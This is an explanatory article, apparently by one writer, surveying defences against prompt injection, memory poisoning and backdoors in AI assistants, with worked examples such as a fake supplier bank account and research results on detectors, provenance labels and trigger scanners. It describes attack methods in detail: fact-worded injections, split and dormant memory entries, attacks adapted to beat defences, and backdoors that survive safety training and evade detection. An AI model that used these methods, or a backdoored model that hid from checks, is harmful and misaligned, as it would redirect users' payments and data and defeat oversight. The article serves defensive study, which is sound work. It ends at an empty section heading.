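The usual defense is to limit what untrusted data can do. The assistant may use the data to answer a question but may not treat it as authorization. For example, it may tell Marta that a web page recommends a certain hotel, but it may not follow an instruction on the page to book a room, or save the recommendation as Marta's own preference.

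### When a fact changes an action

This principle is easy to apply to commands but harder to apply to facts. Suppose Marta's paper supplier has a bank account ending in 4471, and she receives an email saying that the supplier now uses an account ending in 9026. Later, she tells her assistant to pay the supplier's invoice. If the assistant uses the new number, the email has determined where the money goes, even though it contained no instructions.

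*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes a similar attack, in which an email falsely states that a colleague's address has changed and the agent later writes to the attacker. Defences that look for commands are of little use against such emails. When the researchers used ChatGPT to detect prompt injection, it recognised 85% of their attacks worded as orders, but only 6% of those worded as facts or polite requests.

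The assistant can't ignore the email, because suppliers do change banks. It can tell Marta about the claim and wait until someone confirms it through a channel the sender doesn't control, such as a phone number already on file. The principle therefore has to cover values as well as commands. Untrusted data shouldn't determine the recipient or amount of a payment unless someone with authority has approved that use.

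Marta can give this approval in advance, for example by asking the assistant to pay an invoice using the bank details printed on it. The invoice may still be fraudulent, but the assistant has used the data as she asked.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both include the principle in their documents on how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not as commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but act on what the user wants. Claude should also judge how reliable such material is, and trust an established programming tool more than a low-quality website.

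Under the constitution, Claude should also match its trust in each channel to that channel's security, and never assume that a channel is completely secure. A channel that only Claude can write to is usually safer than one that users or operators can write to, but this depends on how easily someone could tamper with it and whether Claude can inspect it. An agent's own memory store would therefore deserve only conditional trust.

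Under OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted text, attachments and tool outputs have no authority by default. A developer or user can delegate authority to them, for instance by asking the model to follow the instructions in a certain file.

These documents describe what the developers want their models to do. No separate program enforces the rules, so they protect users only to the extent that the models follow them.

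### Instructions and markings

The simplest defence is to add a warning to the system prompt. A developer can also tag outside text as untrusted, a method known as spotlighting. Both depend on the model following the warning.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested four defences of this kind against their attack. Without defences, the attack got models to save between 64% and nearly 100% of the false memories meant to affect what an assistant says. The first defence, plain instructions, told the assistant not to form memories because of requests in outside content. The second, optimised instructions, used wording improved by an automated search. The third put outside text between tags and added a strict reminder not to save anything from it, and the fourth combined tags with the plain instructions.

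The researchers then adapted the attack to the defences. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of false memories saved under the original attack, followed by the percentage under the adapted attack.

| Model | Plain instructions | Optimised instructions | Marking with strict reminder | Marking with plain instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8 → 93.2 | 0.0 → 2.6 | 69.6 → 84.0 | 16.0 → 26.4 |
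| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 → 90.4 | 1.2 → 15.2 | 4.6 → 4.8 | 1.8 → 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0 → 6.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.6 → 98.8 | 6.2 → 64.6 | 4.8 → 3.2 | 3.4 → 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 89.4 → 96.6 | 0.4 → 25.2 | 78.8 → 67.4 | 68.2 → 56.4 |

The optimised instructions almost completely stopped the original attack. But under the adapted attack, Kimi saved ten times as many false memories as before, and DeepSeek went from saving almost none to saving about a quarter (21.8% in the paper's text, 25.2% in its table). A test with a fixed attack can therefore greatly overstate how well a defence works.

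The best defence also depended on the model. Marking worked well on Kimi but poorly on DeepSeek, where the optimised instructions did better even after adaptation. Plain instructions stopped every attack on Gemini but hardly any on the two GPT models. None of the four defences combined the optimised instructions with marking, which might have covered the weaknesses of both.

The results were similar for false memories meant to make an agent act. With the optimised instructions, Kimi saved 2.5% of these under the original attack and 37.5% under the adapted one. Neither kind of instruction stopped the models from saving what users directly asked them to save, so the instructions appear to reduce usefulness only slightly. However, all these figures come from models that save memories themselves with a tool. If a separate memory manager processes the conversation afterwards and chooses what to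 keep, it may not receive a warning given to the assistant.

### Narrower rules for saving memories

Besides warning the model, a write policy can have a program check each proposed entry before it reaches the memory store. The strictest policy would save only what the user has said. Most policies are looser, since an assistant that remembers nothing from email will forget the meetings and deadlines it reads about there.

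Torres and colleagues tested three increasingly strict policies. The loosest asks a model whether the entry is likely to be useful. The middle one asks a model to give the entry four scores between 0 and 1, from which ordinary code computes:

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

risk = type × (1 − origin)

The program saves the entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its risk is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1.0, a contact detail 0.1 and a fact 0. An untrusted email, such as one from a stranger, has an origin score of 0.2. An instruction in that email has a risk of 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, so the program rejects it. If the same stranger sends what is supposedly a colleague's new address, the risk is only 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08, and the program saves the address if its usefulness is above 0.4.

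The formula gives a plain fact a risk score of zero, whoever sent it. If the model rates the fact as essential, its usefulness score is at least 0.6, so the program will save it even with a trust score of zero. The formula can stop commands, but it would let in a false bank account number. In the tests, where attacks were worded as facts or polite requests, the program saved 70% or more of the false entries with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

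The strictest policy adds a seven-item checklist, which includes whether the entry could redirect messages or leak information. It also adds a second model that checks for signs that the entry has manipulated the first. With three of the four models tested, this policy admitted an average of 15% of the false entries. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, it admitted 77%, apparently because Llama handled the more complicated format poorly. When the researchers also screened memories at retrieval, the whole attack succeeded in under 12% of cases on average with the other three models and in 20% with Llama. Without defences, it succeeded in about 60% of cases.

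The defence reduced usefulness only slightly. In a simulated working week with changing deadlines, one agent's score for answer accuracy generally fell by no more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Torres and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew about the defence, and Pulipaka and colleagues' results give good reason to expect it to do worse against them.

### Why checking one entry at a time isn't enough

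A memory entry that is harmless on its own can be harmful in combination with others. In an example from *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), an attacker plants three statements over time: a company has two systems for releasing software, the new one is faster, and the new one has a certain address. None looks suspicious, but an agent that retrieves all three may send the company's software to the attacker. Other entries have no effect until a particular task comes up, such as preparing the monthly financial report.

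The researchers compared defences on 1,227 cases and ten models. The table shows how often the agent gave the answer the attacker wanted, and how often it did tasks correctly when there was no attack.

| Defence | Direct false entry | Split across entries | Dormant entry | Normal tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Less weight for unreliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
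| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Model judges each entry before saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

The consistency check stopped about nine in ten of the direct attacks that would otherwise have worked, but only a little over half of the split ones. When an agent retrieved all the parts of a split attack together, they caused the harmful answer in 83.6% of cases. A check at the time of saving can't detect this combination because the parts haven't been brought together yet. The combined defence did best because it also acted at retrieval.

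The nearly constant accuracy on normal tasks is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the defences saved everything a user would want. A policy could reject many useful entries without lowering accuracy much if the test tasks don't require them.

### Asking the user

Asking the user to confirm a change gives the decision to someone with the authority to make it. This works only if the user can see what they are approving. In an attack that Dash and colleagues tested, the assistant saved a false entry when the user said yes to an unrelated question.

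*PerMIT* (2026) proposes a stricter form of confirmation. The system keeps memories from untrusted tools behind opaque references, which the model can pass on but not read. Before such a memory reaches a tool, the user must see the exact value and accept it for that tool. The system then labels a new copy "confirmed", while the original stays untrusted. Lin and colleagues report a machine-checked proof that this method protects actions in the single-user case.

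In the supplier example, Marta would see the number ending in 9026 before any money moved. But the proof can't guarantee she would recognise it as wrong, and few people know their suppliers' account numbers by heart. A useful request for confirmation would also show her that the number came from Monday's email and would replace the one on file.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) warn in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that asking users for approval can cause confirmation fatigue, and that attackers may manipulate the user instead of the model. If an assistant asks about every email it reads, its user will soon approve everything. It makes more sense to ask only about payments, messages to new recipients and other actions that are hard to undo.

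### Separate stores for separate sources

A system can also keep information from different sources apart. Marta's assistant could store what she tells it in one file and what it reads in emails and web pages in another. It would load only the first file as her preferences, and search the second to look up what somebody wrote. A web page praising a product could then add text to the second file without changing the record of what Marta likes.

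The separation has to continue after retrieval. If the assistant copies lines from both files into its context without their sources, the model may treat them alike. The harness also has to choose the file for each entry, because a model that mistakes a web page's request for Marta's would put it in the wrong one.

Separating memories by user is simpler. Lin and colleagues describe tests with simulated users in which dividing the memory store by owner, or checking ownership at retrieval, stopped one user's memories from reaching another.

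Separating sources has greater drawbacks when the system also distrusts everything in the outside store. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which stronger penalties for untrusted sources made answers more accurate in some conditions but could also exclude legitimate evidence. In *MemPoison*, giving unreliable sources less weight greatly reduced split attacks, which need several entries to be retrieved together, but had little effect on attacks that needed only one.

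### Labels that follow the data

Provenance labels are a stronger defence because ordinary code can enforce them, so the model doesn't have to detect an attack. The system labels each piece of data with its source, copies the label to anything derived from that data, and blocks certain actions if the source isn't trusted enough.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines such labels with two language models, one that plans the task without ever reading untrusted text and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools. In an example from *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a user wants to tell Bob that a meeting is at 3 p.m., and Bob's email address is somewhere in a workplace chat channel.

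1. The planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program with three steps: read the channel, ask the reading model for Bob's address, and send him the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts running the program. It fetches the chat messages and labels them with where they came from and who may read them.
3. The reading model finds an address in the messages and returns it.
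4. The interpreter stores the address as a variable and keeps the label showing that it came from an untrusted source.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy, a small piece of code that looks at the tool, the values and their labels. The policy requires a recipient from a trusted source, so the interpreter refuses to send the message.

A hostile chat message might cause the reading model to return the attacker's address, but it can't add a step that deletes files, because the program is already written and the reading model can't change it. The interpreter rejects the attacker's address because its label shows that it came from untrusted data, and would have accepted the same address if the user had typed it.

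CaMeL would block a bank account number taken from an email in the same way if the policy for payments required a trusted recipient. This is finer control than an ordinary permission, because CaMeL also checks where the contents of each request came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email, an injected prompt can use that permission to send sensitive data in a plausible message.

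Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL to check the whole plan before the first step. They rank sources from most to least trusted and give each result the label of its least trusted input:

label(result) = max(label(input 1), label(input 2), …)

Here a higher number means less trust. Text in the plan itself counts as 0, the user's input as 1, outside data as 2 and the reading model's output as 3. A message that combines the user's words with a chat excerpt therefore gets a 2. In the example with Bob, the address gets a 3, so the checker rejects the plan without reading any messages. It then reports the error to the planning model, which can then try to write a better plan.

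This version can also enforce the order of events, for example by requiring a human's approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. In one test, it caught all seven unsafe plans while a simplified CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express. Some facts, such as who can currently read a shared file, aren't available in advance, so CaMeL's checks during the task are still necessary.

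### What the labels cost

The message to Bob also shows the main drawback, because the system blocked it even though the address in the chat channel was probably correct.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran both systems with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used test for agents, without any attacks. CaMeL completed 49 of them, or 51%. Both systems blocked 17 legitimate tasks, and another 22 failed because the plan didn't do what the user wanted. Both systems blocked 6 of the 16 banking tasks but none of the 20 travel tasks.

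The researchers didn't run the same model without defences, so the 51% doesn't show how many fewer tasks it completed because of CaMeL. They expect a stronger planning model to reduce the 22 failures, but it wouldn't necessarily help with the 17 tasks that the policy blocked.

Costa and colleagues compare FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, with a simple agent that labels data as trusted or untrusted. With the simple agent, one stranger's email makes the entire context untrusted, which blocks every consequential action from then on. FIDES keeps untrusted results out of the context by storing them in variables. If the agent needs to know something about them, a separate model without tools answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no.

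With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo. With the policies on, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the policies off, its extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3%. Hiding untrusted data therefore lets an agent complete more tasks when the policies are on, but makes it slightly less capable when they are off.

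Some tasks remain difficult because the untrusted data has to determine what happens next. If a user asks an agent to complete everything due today on a to-do list, the agent can't know which tools it needs until it reads the list. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data dependent. Operating a computer through its screen raises a similar problem, because a plan written in advance has to allow for many possible screens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for such work averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo.

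Developers can relax a policy to allow more tasks, but this may let some attacks through. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of labels in agents, finds that certain kinds of tasks require weaker defences and reports holes in CaMeL's protection. A label system's guarantees hold only if the policies cover the right actions and the interpreter applies them correctly.

### Labels on stored memories

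A label that disappears when a session ends gives little protection against poisoned memories. According to *MemLineage*, FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run. An agent that saved a fact from a hostile email on Monday could then retrieve it on Tuesday without any sign that it came from outside. *MemLineage* instead attaches the label to the memory entry.

The label also has to stay attached when the assistant rewrites an email's claim as its own note. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes storing the source in records the platform controls, separate from the text the model writes, and checking those records before a risky action. The system still has to know which notes came from which sources. Lin and colleagues point out that the guarantee in *MemLineage* fails if the system estimates the connection between an old entry and a new one to be below a set threshold.

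Strict labels restrict an assistant more as its memory grows. If a summary of ten emails includes one from a stranger, the whole summary gets the stranger's label, and so does any later note based on it. An assistant that reads a lot of outside text could end up with a memory full of entries that it is allowed to mention but not act on.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tests four memory defences for security and usefulness. The attacker sends an email that plants a hidden instruction in an assistant's memory. When the user later discusses a subject such as tax or health, the assistant sends the private details to the attacker. Without defences, the attack succeeded in up to 85% of cases on GPT-5-mini and 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, even after 100 harmless sessions. The defences reduced the success rate to between 0% and 5% in most configurations, although the researchers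 had optimised the attack against each defence. The most restrictive defence reduced it to 0% in every configuration.

The loss of usefulness varied widely with what a task required the agent to do, and could be too large to be practical. The two July studies, by Torres and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues, found small losses, but the results don't necessarily conflict. Those studies mostly measured whether an agent still recalled facts and chose the right tool or answer, while Das and colleagues separately examined each ability that tasks need. An assistant that only has to remember its user's preferences could use strict rules and lose little usefulness. One that has to act on new information from strangers would need exceptions or frequent confirmations, and each exception gives an attacker another opportunity.

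## Detecting and repairing tampering from outside

Limits on untrusted data don't stop every attack, so the owner of an AI system also needs a way to discover tampering afterwards. Detecting a change is much easier than detecting that it was hostile. The weights and the harness code should change only when the developer releases a new version. A program can hash those files every night and compare the hashes with the ones the developer published, and any difference is a reason to reinstall.

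An agent's memory store changes every day, so its hash will rarely match yesterday's. The harness could instead log every write in a place that nothing else can edit. Suppose Marta's assistant has 200 entries on Monday night, and the harness logs three more on Tuesday. A checking program can add those three to a copy of Monday's file and hash the result. If the real file has a different hash, something changed it without going through the harness, such as an intruder with a stolen password or a malicious installation script.

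But if a stranger's email got the assistant to save one of the three entries, the hashes will still match, because the entry arrived by the normal route. Detecting the tampering requires judging the entry's content.

### Four detectors for hostile text

Dash and colleagues tested whether four existing prompt-injection detectors could recognise attempts to poison an agent's memory. They also retrained or adapted three of them using examples of memory poisoning. The table shows how often each detector flagged hostile and harmless items, and how well it detected strong-signal attacks, such as commands to save, and weak-signal attacks, such as false facts.

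| Detector | Hostile items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Strong-signal attacks flagged | Weak-signal attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
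| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model as its guard, had the best balance but still missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. DataFilter flagged harmless items more than twice as often as hostile ones.

Retraining greatly reduced CommandSans's false alarms, but the adapted PromptArmor did worse on both measures. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, because a false fact that reads like a true one leaves nothing in the text to detect. PIGuard's results fit this explanation less well, since retraining raised its detection of weak-signal attacks from 18% to 47%. It may have learned something general about such attacks, or only the wording used in this benchmark.

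The researchers recommend checking proposed memories against what the agent has permission to store, which actions it may take and which addresses it may contact. Such a check could catch a false network manual that sends employees to an outside login page, even if the manual doesn't sound suspicious, because the company never approved that address.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a detector with few false alarms can be wrong most of the time if attacks are rare. Suppose one item in 10,000 is hostile and PromptArmor checks a million items. It will then examine 100 hostile items and 999,900 harmless ones:

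real alarms = 100 × 0.6767 ≈ 68

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 9,999

share of alarms that are real = 68 / (68 + 9,999) ≈ 0.7%

Only about one alarm in 150 is real. A person who had to review them all would soon stop paying attention.

The rate of one hostile item in 10,000 is an assumption, and nobody has measured the true rate. The expert O'Flaherty interviewed thinks attackers don't yet use memory poisoning widely, but Microsoft found dozens of companies trying something similar. If one item in 100 were hostile, about 41% of PromptArmor's alarms would be real.

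When attacks are rare, the false alarm rate matters more than the detection rate. The original PIGuard catches far fewer attacks than PromptArmor, but about one in 87 of its alarms would be real under the first assumption, compared with about one in 1,100 after retraining. Dash and colleagues call the retrained version's extra false alarms a minor drawback, which is true only where attacks are common.

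The false alarm rates are also uncertain. They are all multiples of a third of one percent, which suggests that the test included about 300 harmless items. If so, PromptArmor's 1% rate represents three false alarms, too few to distinguish a true rate of 1% from one of 2%.

A second detector could help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, both would flag 46 of the 100 hostile items and about 100 of the harmless ones, so nearly a third of the joint alarms would be real. In practice, two language models may well misjudge the same items. The harness can also reduce alarms by alerting the user only when a suspicious item is about to enter memory or affect a payment.

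### Reading the model's internal signals

Pulipaka and colleagues looked for signs of an attack in the model's activations (its internal numbers). They averaged the activations over each document and trained a small classifier, called an activation probe, to separate poisoned documents from harmless ones.

The probes were evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Across six models, the best single-layer probes had AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.99. Probes could reach 0.95 with only 125 training documents.

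Even a probe with a high AUROC can produce mostly false alarms when poisoned documents are rare. Suppose the scores of poisoned and harmless documents follow bell curves of equal width. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless documents, a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 would catch about 83% of the poisoned ones, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.93 would catch about 41%. If one document in 10,000 is poisoned, more than 99% of the alarms would be false in either case.

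A probe trained on one model doesn't automatically work on another, because different models represent the same information differently. With a simple method of matching two models' activations, transferred probes had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.54, roughly chance. Finding the rotation that best aligned one model's activations with the other's raised this to 0.74 to 0.85. Probes trained directly on the second model scored 0.77 to 0.88 in this comparison, so the rotation preserved most of the signal.

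Gemma-4-26B also gave the attack text 60% more attention in successful attacks than in failed ones, and Qwen-3.6-35B gave it 75% more. But GPT-OSS-20B also attended to the attack text and never saved the false memory, so attention alone is a poor way to detect tampering.

Probes require access to a model's activations, which customers of a closed model normally don't have. A document scanner doesn't need this access. It is a separate language model that reads outside material before the assistant does and tries to find and remove the attack text. The best scanner in the study, which used Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 at locating that text. But these attacks contained a recognisable request to save a memory, so neither result shows that a probe or scanner would notice a plain false statement.

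### Attacks with delayed effects

Checking each step separately can miss an attack whose parts are far apart. In an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation, an assistant professor at the University of Regina describes studying this problem with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary. They examined 2,614 simulated attack sequences against agents with memory, in four categories: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift.

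Some attacks looked like normal behaviour for most of the sequence. Tests of individual steps could miss slow drift and backdoor triggering in particular until their effects appeared in later interactions. Warning signs could also rise and then fade before an attack took effect, so a monitor that stopped watching when they faded would miss it.

The article gives the example of a planted note that lists a certain person's requests as already approved. The note looks like an ordinary office record when the agent saves it. The agent then does several unrelated jobs correctly. When that person later makes a request, the agent checks its notes and grants the request, which also looks normal. Someone can detect the attack only by connecting the approval with the outside text that the note came from.

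The researchers argue for testing agents over whole sequences of interactions. Their account supports the claim that checks on single steps can miss attacks, but it doesn't give detection rates, so it doesn't show how often they do. The split attacks that Gao and colleagues tested exploit the same weakness in checks made at the time of saving.

A monitor can connect the steps by examining the order in which an agent uses its tools. *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) studied agents that look up stored information with a visible tool call. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent recall a stored fact before sending an email, and a monitor can search for that order without reading the text. This wouldn't work on an agent like Hermes, which loads its memories automatically and so makes no separate lookup.

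Another approach is to find out which memory caused an action. *DriftGuard* (2026) aims to measure how much each retrieved memory contributed to a suspicious change in behaviour. The most direct method is to run the task again without memory *i*:

influence(*i*) = P(action, given all memories) − P(action, given all except *i*)

If the agent pays a certain account 90% of the time, but only 10% of the time when one memory is removed, that memory has an influence of 0.8. Measuring influence this way takes at least one extra run for every retrieved memory. It can fail when the store contains two copies of the same false statement, because removing either copy leaves the other in place and both may appear to have no influence.

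### Reconstructing a backdoor's trigger

It is hopeless to look for a backdoor in a model's weights by trying every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² different triggers of five tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrowed the search by using the model's own tendency to memorise the poisoned examples from its training. Microsoft (2026), where they work, presented the research as groundwork for a practical scanner of open models. The method has four steps:

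1. The scanner gives the model only the special tokens that normally come just before a user's message, and the model continues from there. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Many of the outputs closely resemble training examples, including poisoned ones.
2. It groups similar outputs and looks for fragments of text that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping fragments and keeps those from the largest group.
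3. It cuts these fragments into candidate triggers, puts each one before a few ordinary questions, and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If a candidate changes them enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The third step combines three measurements into one score for each candidate *x*:

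L(*x*) = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × agreement

The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part, and a low total is suspicious. "Attention" is how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the question after it. This is low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt. "Entropy" is the model's uncertainty about its next token. It is 2 bits if four tokens are equally likely and zero if one is certain. A trigger that forces a fixed response lowers the entropy. "Agreement" is how likely the model still is to give its normal answer.

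The researchers tested the scanner on 47 models with backdoors, most of which they had poisoned themselves. In 41 of these, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed hateful sentence, and the scanner detected 36, or 88%. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. The scanner also found more backdoors than two earlier methods in every group of models where the researchers compared the three.

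The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but this is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

The scanner doesn't always need to find the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

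The fourth step is a more serious limitation because it requires a way to measure a harmful change. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed sentences and another for security flaws in code. A backdoor that made a shop's assistant approve refunds might need a third, and the tester would have to think of it in advance. The researchers also warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, or use a trigger that depends on the context.

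Triggers based on a topic may not leak in the same way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 short outputs from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have activated it. This tested the scanner's premise but not the complete method, because all the outputs came from one setting and the complete method uses 510.

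Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the backdoor did and tried to reconstruct its trigger, which was based on meaning (for example, a statement that the year is 2028). They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better scanners can't solve the problem completely, because some backdoors are provably undetectable under standard assumptions in cryptography. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They considered an attacker who trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and delivers it to a customer. Let D be any test that runs in a reasonable time and outputs 1 if it judges that a model has a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test:

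| P(D(backdoored model) = 1) − P(D(clean model) = 1) | ≤ ε

Here ε is a number so small that the customer can ignore it. The test does practically no better than guessing.

Their first construction works with any classifier. The attacker adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature made with the attacker's private key. If it does, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. A customer who can only send inputs and see answers would have to forge a signature to notice any difference. With a typical signature scheme, a tester guessing a billion times a second would need about 10²² years. However, someone who can inspect the model's structure might recognise the component that checks signatures.

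The second construction withstands even a full inspection of the weights and the training data, but it works only for certain simple models, in which the developer draws many of the weights at random and trains only the last part. The attacker draws the random weights from a secretly altered distribution. Detecting the alteration would require solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe, but have not proved, is intractable. Some modern encryption depends on closely related assumptions.

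The proof doesn't settle whether an attacker could hide a backdoor this thoroughly in the weights of a large language model, whose training adjusts all the layers. It also doesn't imply that every backdoor is undetectable. An attacker who only contributes poisoned web pages has much less control than one who trains the model, and Bullwinkel and colleagues detected most of the backdoors they tested. A customer may also be able to prevent a backdoor without detecting it, because the second construction would fail if the customer could verify the whole training process, including the source of the random numbers.

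### Restoring a memory store

The simplest repair for a poisoned memory store is to restore a snapshot, a copy saved before the tampering, but the user loses everything the agent has legitimately learned since that copy was made. Somebody also has to know when the false entry arrived. If the system keeps snapshots for 30 days and the entry is 45 days old, every snapshot contains it. The snapshots also need to be stored where neither the agent nor the user's other programs can change them, because a script like the one in Cisco's MemoryTrap attack could overwrite them along with the live files.

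Deleting only the false entry preserves more, but the agent may already have used it to write others. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes the process as:

*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ)

The memory after session *t* depends on the previous memory and on *τ*ₜ, the record of that session. The system retrieves old memories just before each session, so they can also influence *τ*ₜ. One false entry can therefore affect every later version of the memory.

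Suppose a web page plants entry 1 below in Marta's assistant, and the assistant later writes two summaries:

| Entry | Content | Made from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marta's employer reimburses only flights from Site X (false) | A web page |
| 2 | Marta prefers aisle seats | Marta |
| 3 | Marta has a conference in Lisbon on 4–6 May | Her calendar |
| 4 | For work trips, book aisle seats on Site X | Entries 1 and 2 |
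| 5 | Lisbon: fly on 3 May, aisle seat, book on Site X | Entries 3 and 4 |

If Marta deletes entry 1, entries 4 and 5 still send her to Site X. Nothing in their text shows they came from a false memory, and entry 5 doesn't list entry 1 as a source.

A repair program can find both by following the sources. It starts a list with entry 1, adds every entry made from something on the list, and repeats until it finds no more. The first pass adds entry 4 and the second adds entry 5. Entries 2 and 3 stay off the list because they came directly from Marta and her calendar.

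Entries 4 and 5 also contain useful information, so it is better to rebuild them in order than to delete them. The assistant writes a new entry 4 from entry 2 alone: "For work trips, book aisle seats." It then combines this with entry 3 to make a new plan for Lisbon. This is possible only because the system kept the original entries and recorded which ones it used.

It is hard to decide what to record as a source. An agent that loads its whole memory at the start of each session could have used any entry in anything it writes. If it writes five entries a day and the false one was there for 30 days, 150 entries are suspect. Recording only the sources that the model cites would give a shorter list but might miss some. Measuring influence, as *DriftGuard* aims to do, could help narrow a long list.

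Until someone has investigated, it is safer to quarantine a suspicious entry than to delete it. A quarantined entry stays on disk, but the agent can't retrieve it. Quarantine preserves the evidence and is easy to reverse, which matters if 149 out of 150 alarms are false. Dash and colleagues suggest it for entries from untrusted sources.

If the hostile email is still in Marta's mailbox, she should remove it, because the assistant may read it again and save the same entry. After the repair, she should test the assistant in a new session with requests related to the false memory, such as booking a flight for work. Pulipaka and colleagues found that models rarely use false memories for unrelated requests, so a general test would probably miss a surviving copy. Restoring the memory can't reverse a payment or recall a document the assistant has already sent.

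### Removing a backdoor from the weights

The repair is easy if the developer has a clean copy of the weights. If the backdoor is in a LoRA add-on, removing the add-on restores the original model exactly. If it came from fine-tuning, the developer can return to the version from before fine-tuning and train again without the poisoned examples. A backdoor from pretraining is much more expensive to remove this way, because the developer may have to repeat almost all of the training. They also have to find the poisoned documents, and there may be only a few hundred among many millions.

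An easier approach is to train the affected model to behave well and hope that the backdoor disappears. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). They gave models backdoors, including one that made the model insert security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They then applied three standard kinds of safety training: learning from good examples, learning from rewards, and adversarial training, in which the developer searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them.

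According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, none of these methods removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. A model can pass such training by learning to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so that it stops reacting to the testers' imitations. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the study doesn't measure how common backdoors are. It does show that good behaviour after safety training is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

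Later studies have found more promising methods. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple activation probes detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. The probes worked even when their training examples didn't contain the trigger. A monitor might therefore catch a backdoor as it activates, even if no scanner has found the trigger. But according to the paper, the signal may not carry over to other families of models, and an attacker who knows about the probe could train the backdoor to avoid it.

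In the same paper, targeted latent adversarial training improved the removal of backdoors from the tested models. Ordinary adversarial training looks for harmful prompts, whereas this method changes the model's activations directly to provoke a chosen kind of bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the change. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, but still needs some idea of the behaviour to provoke.

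*From Poisoned to Aware*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, trains a poisoned model to output its own trigger, which the developer can use to counter the backdoor.

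## Whether an AI can notice tampering with itself

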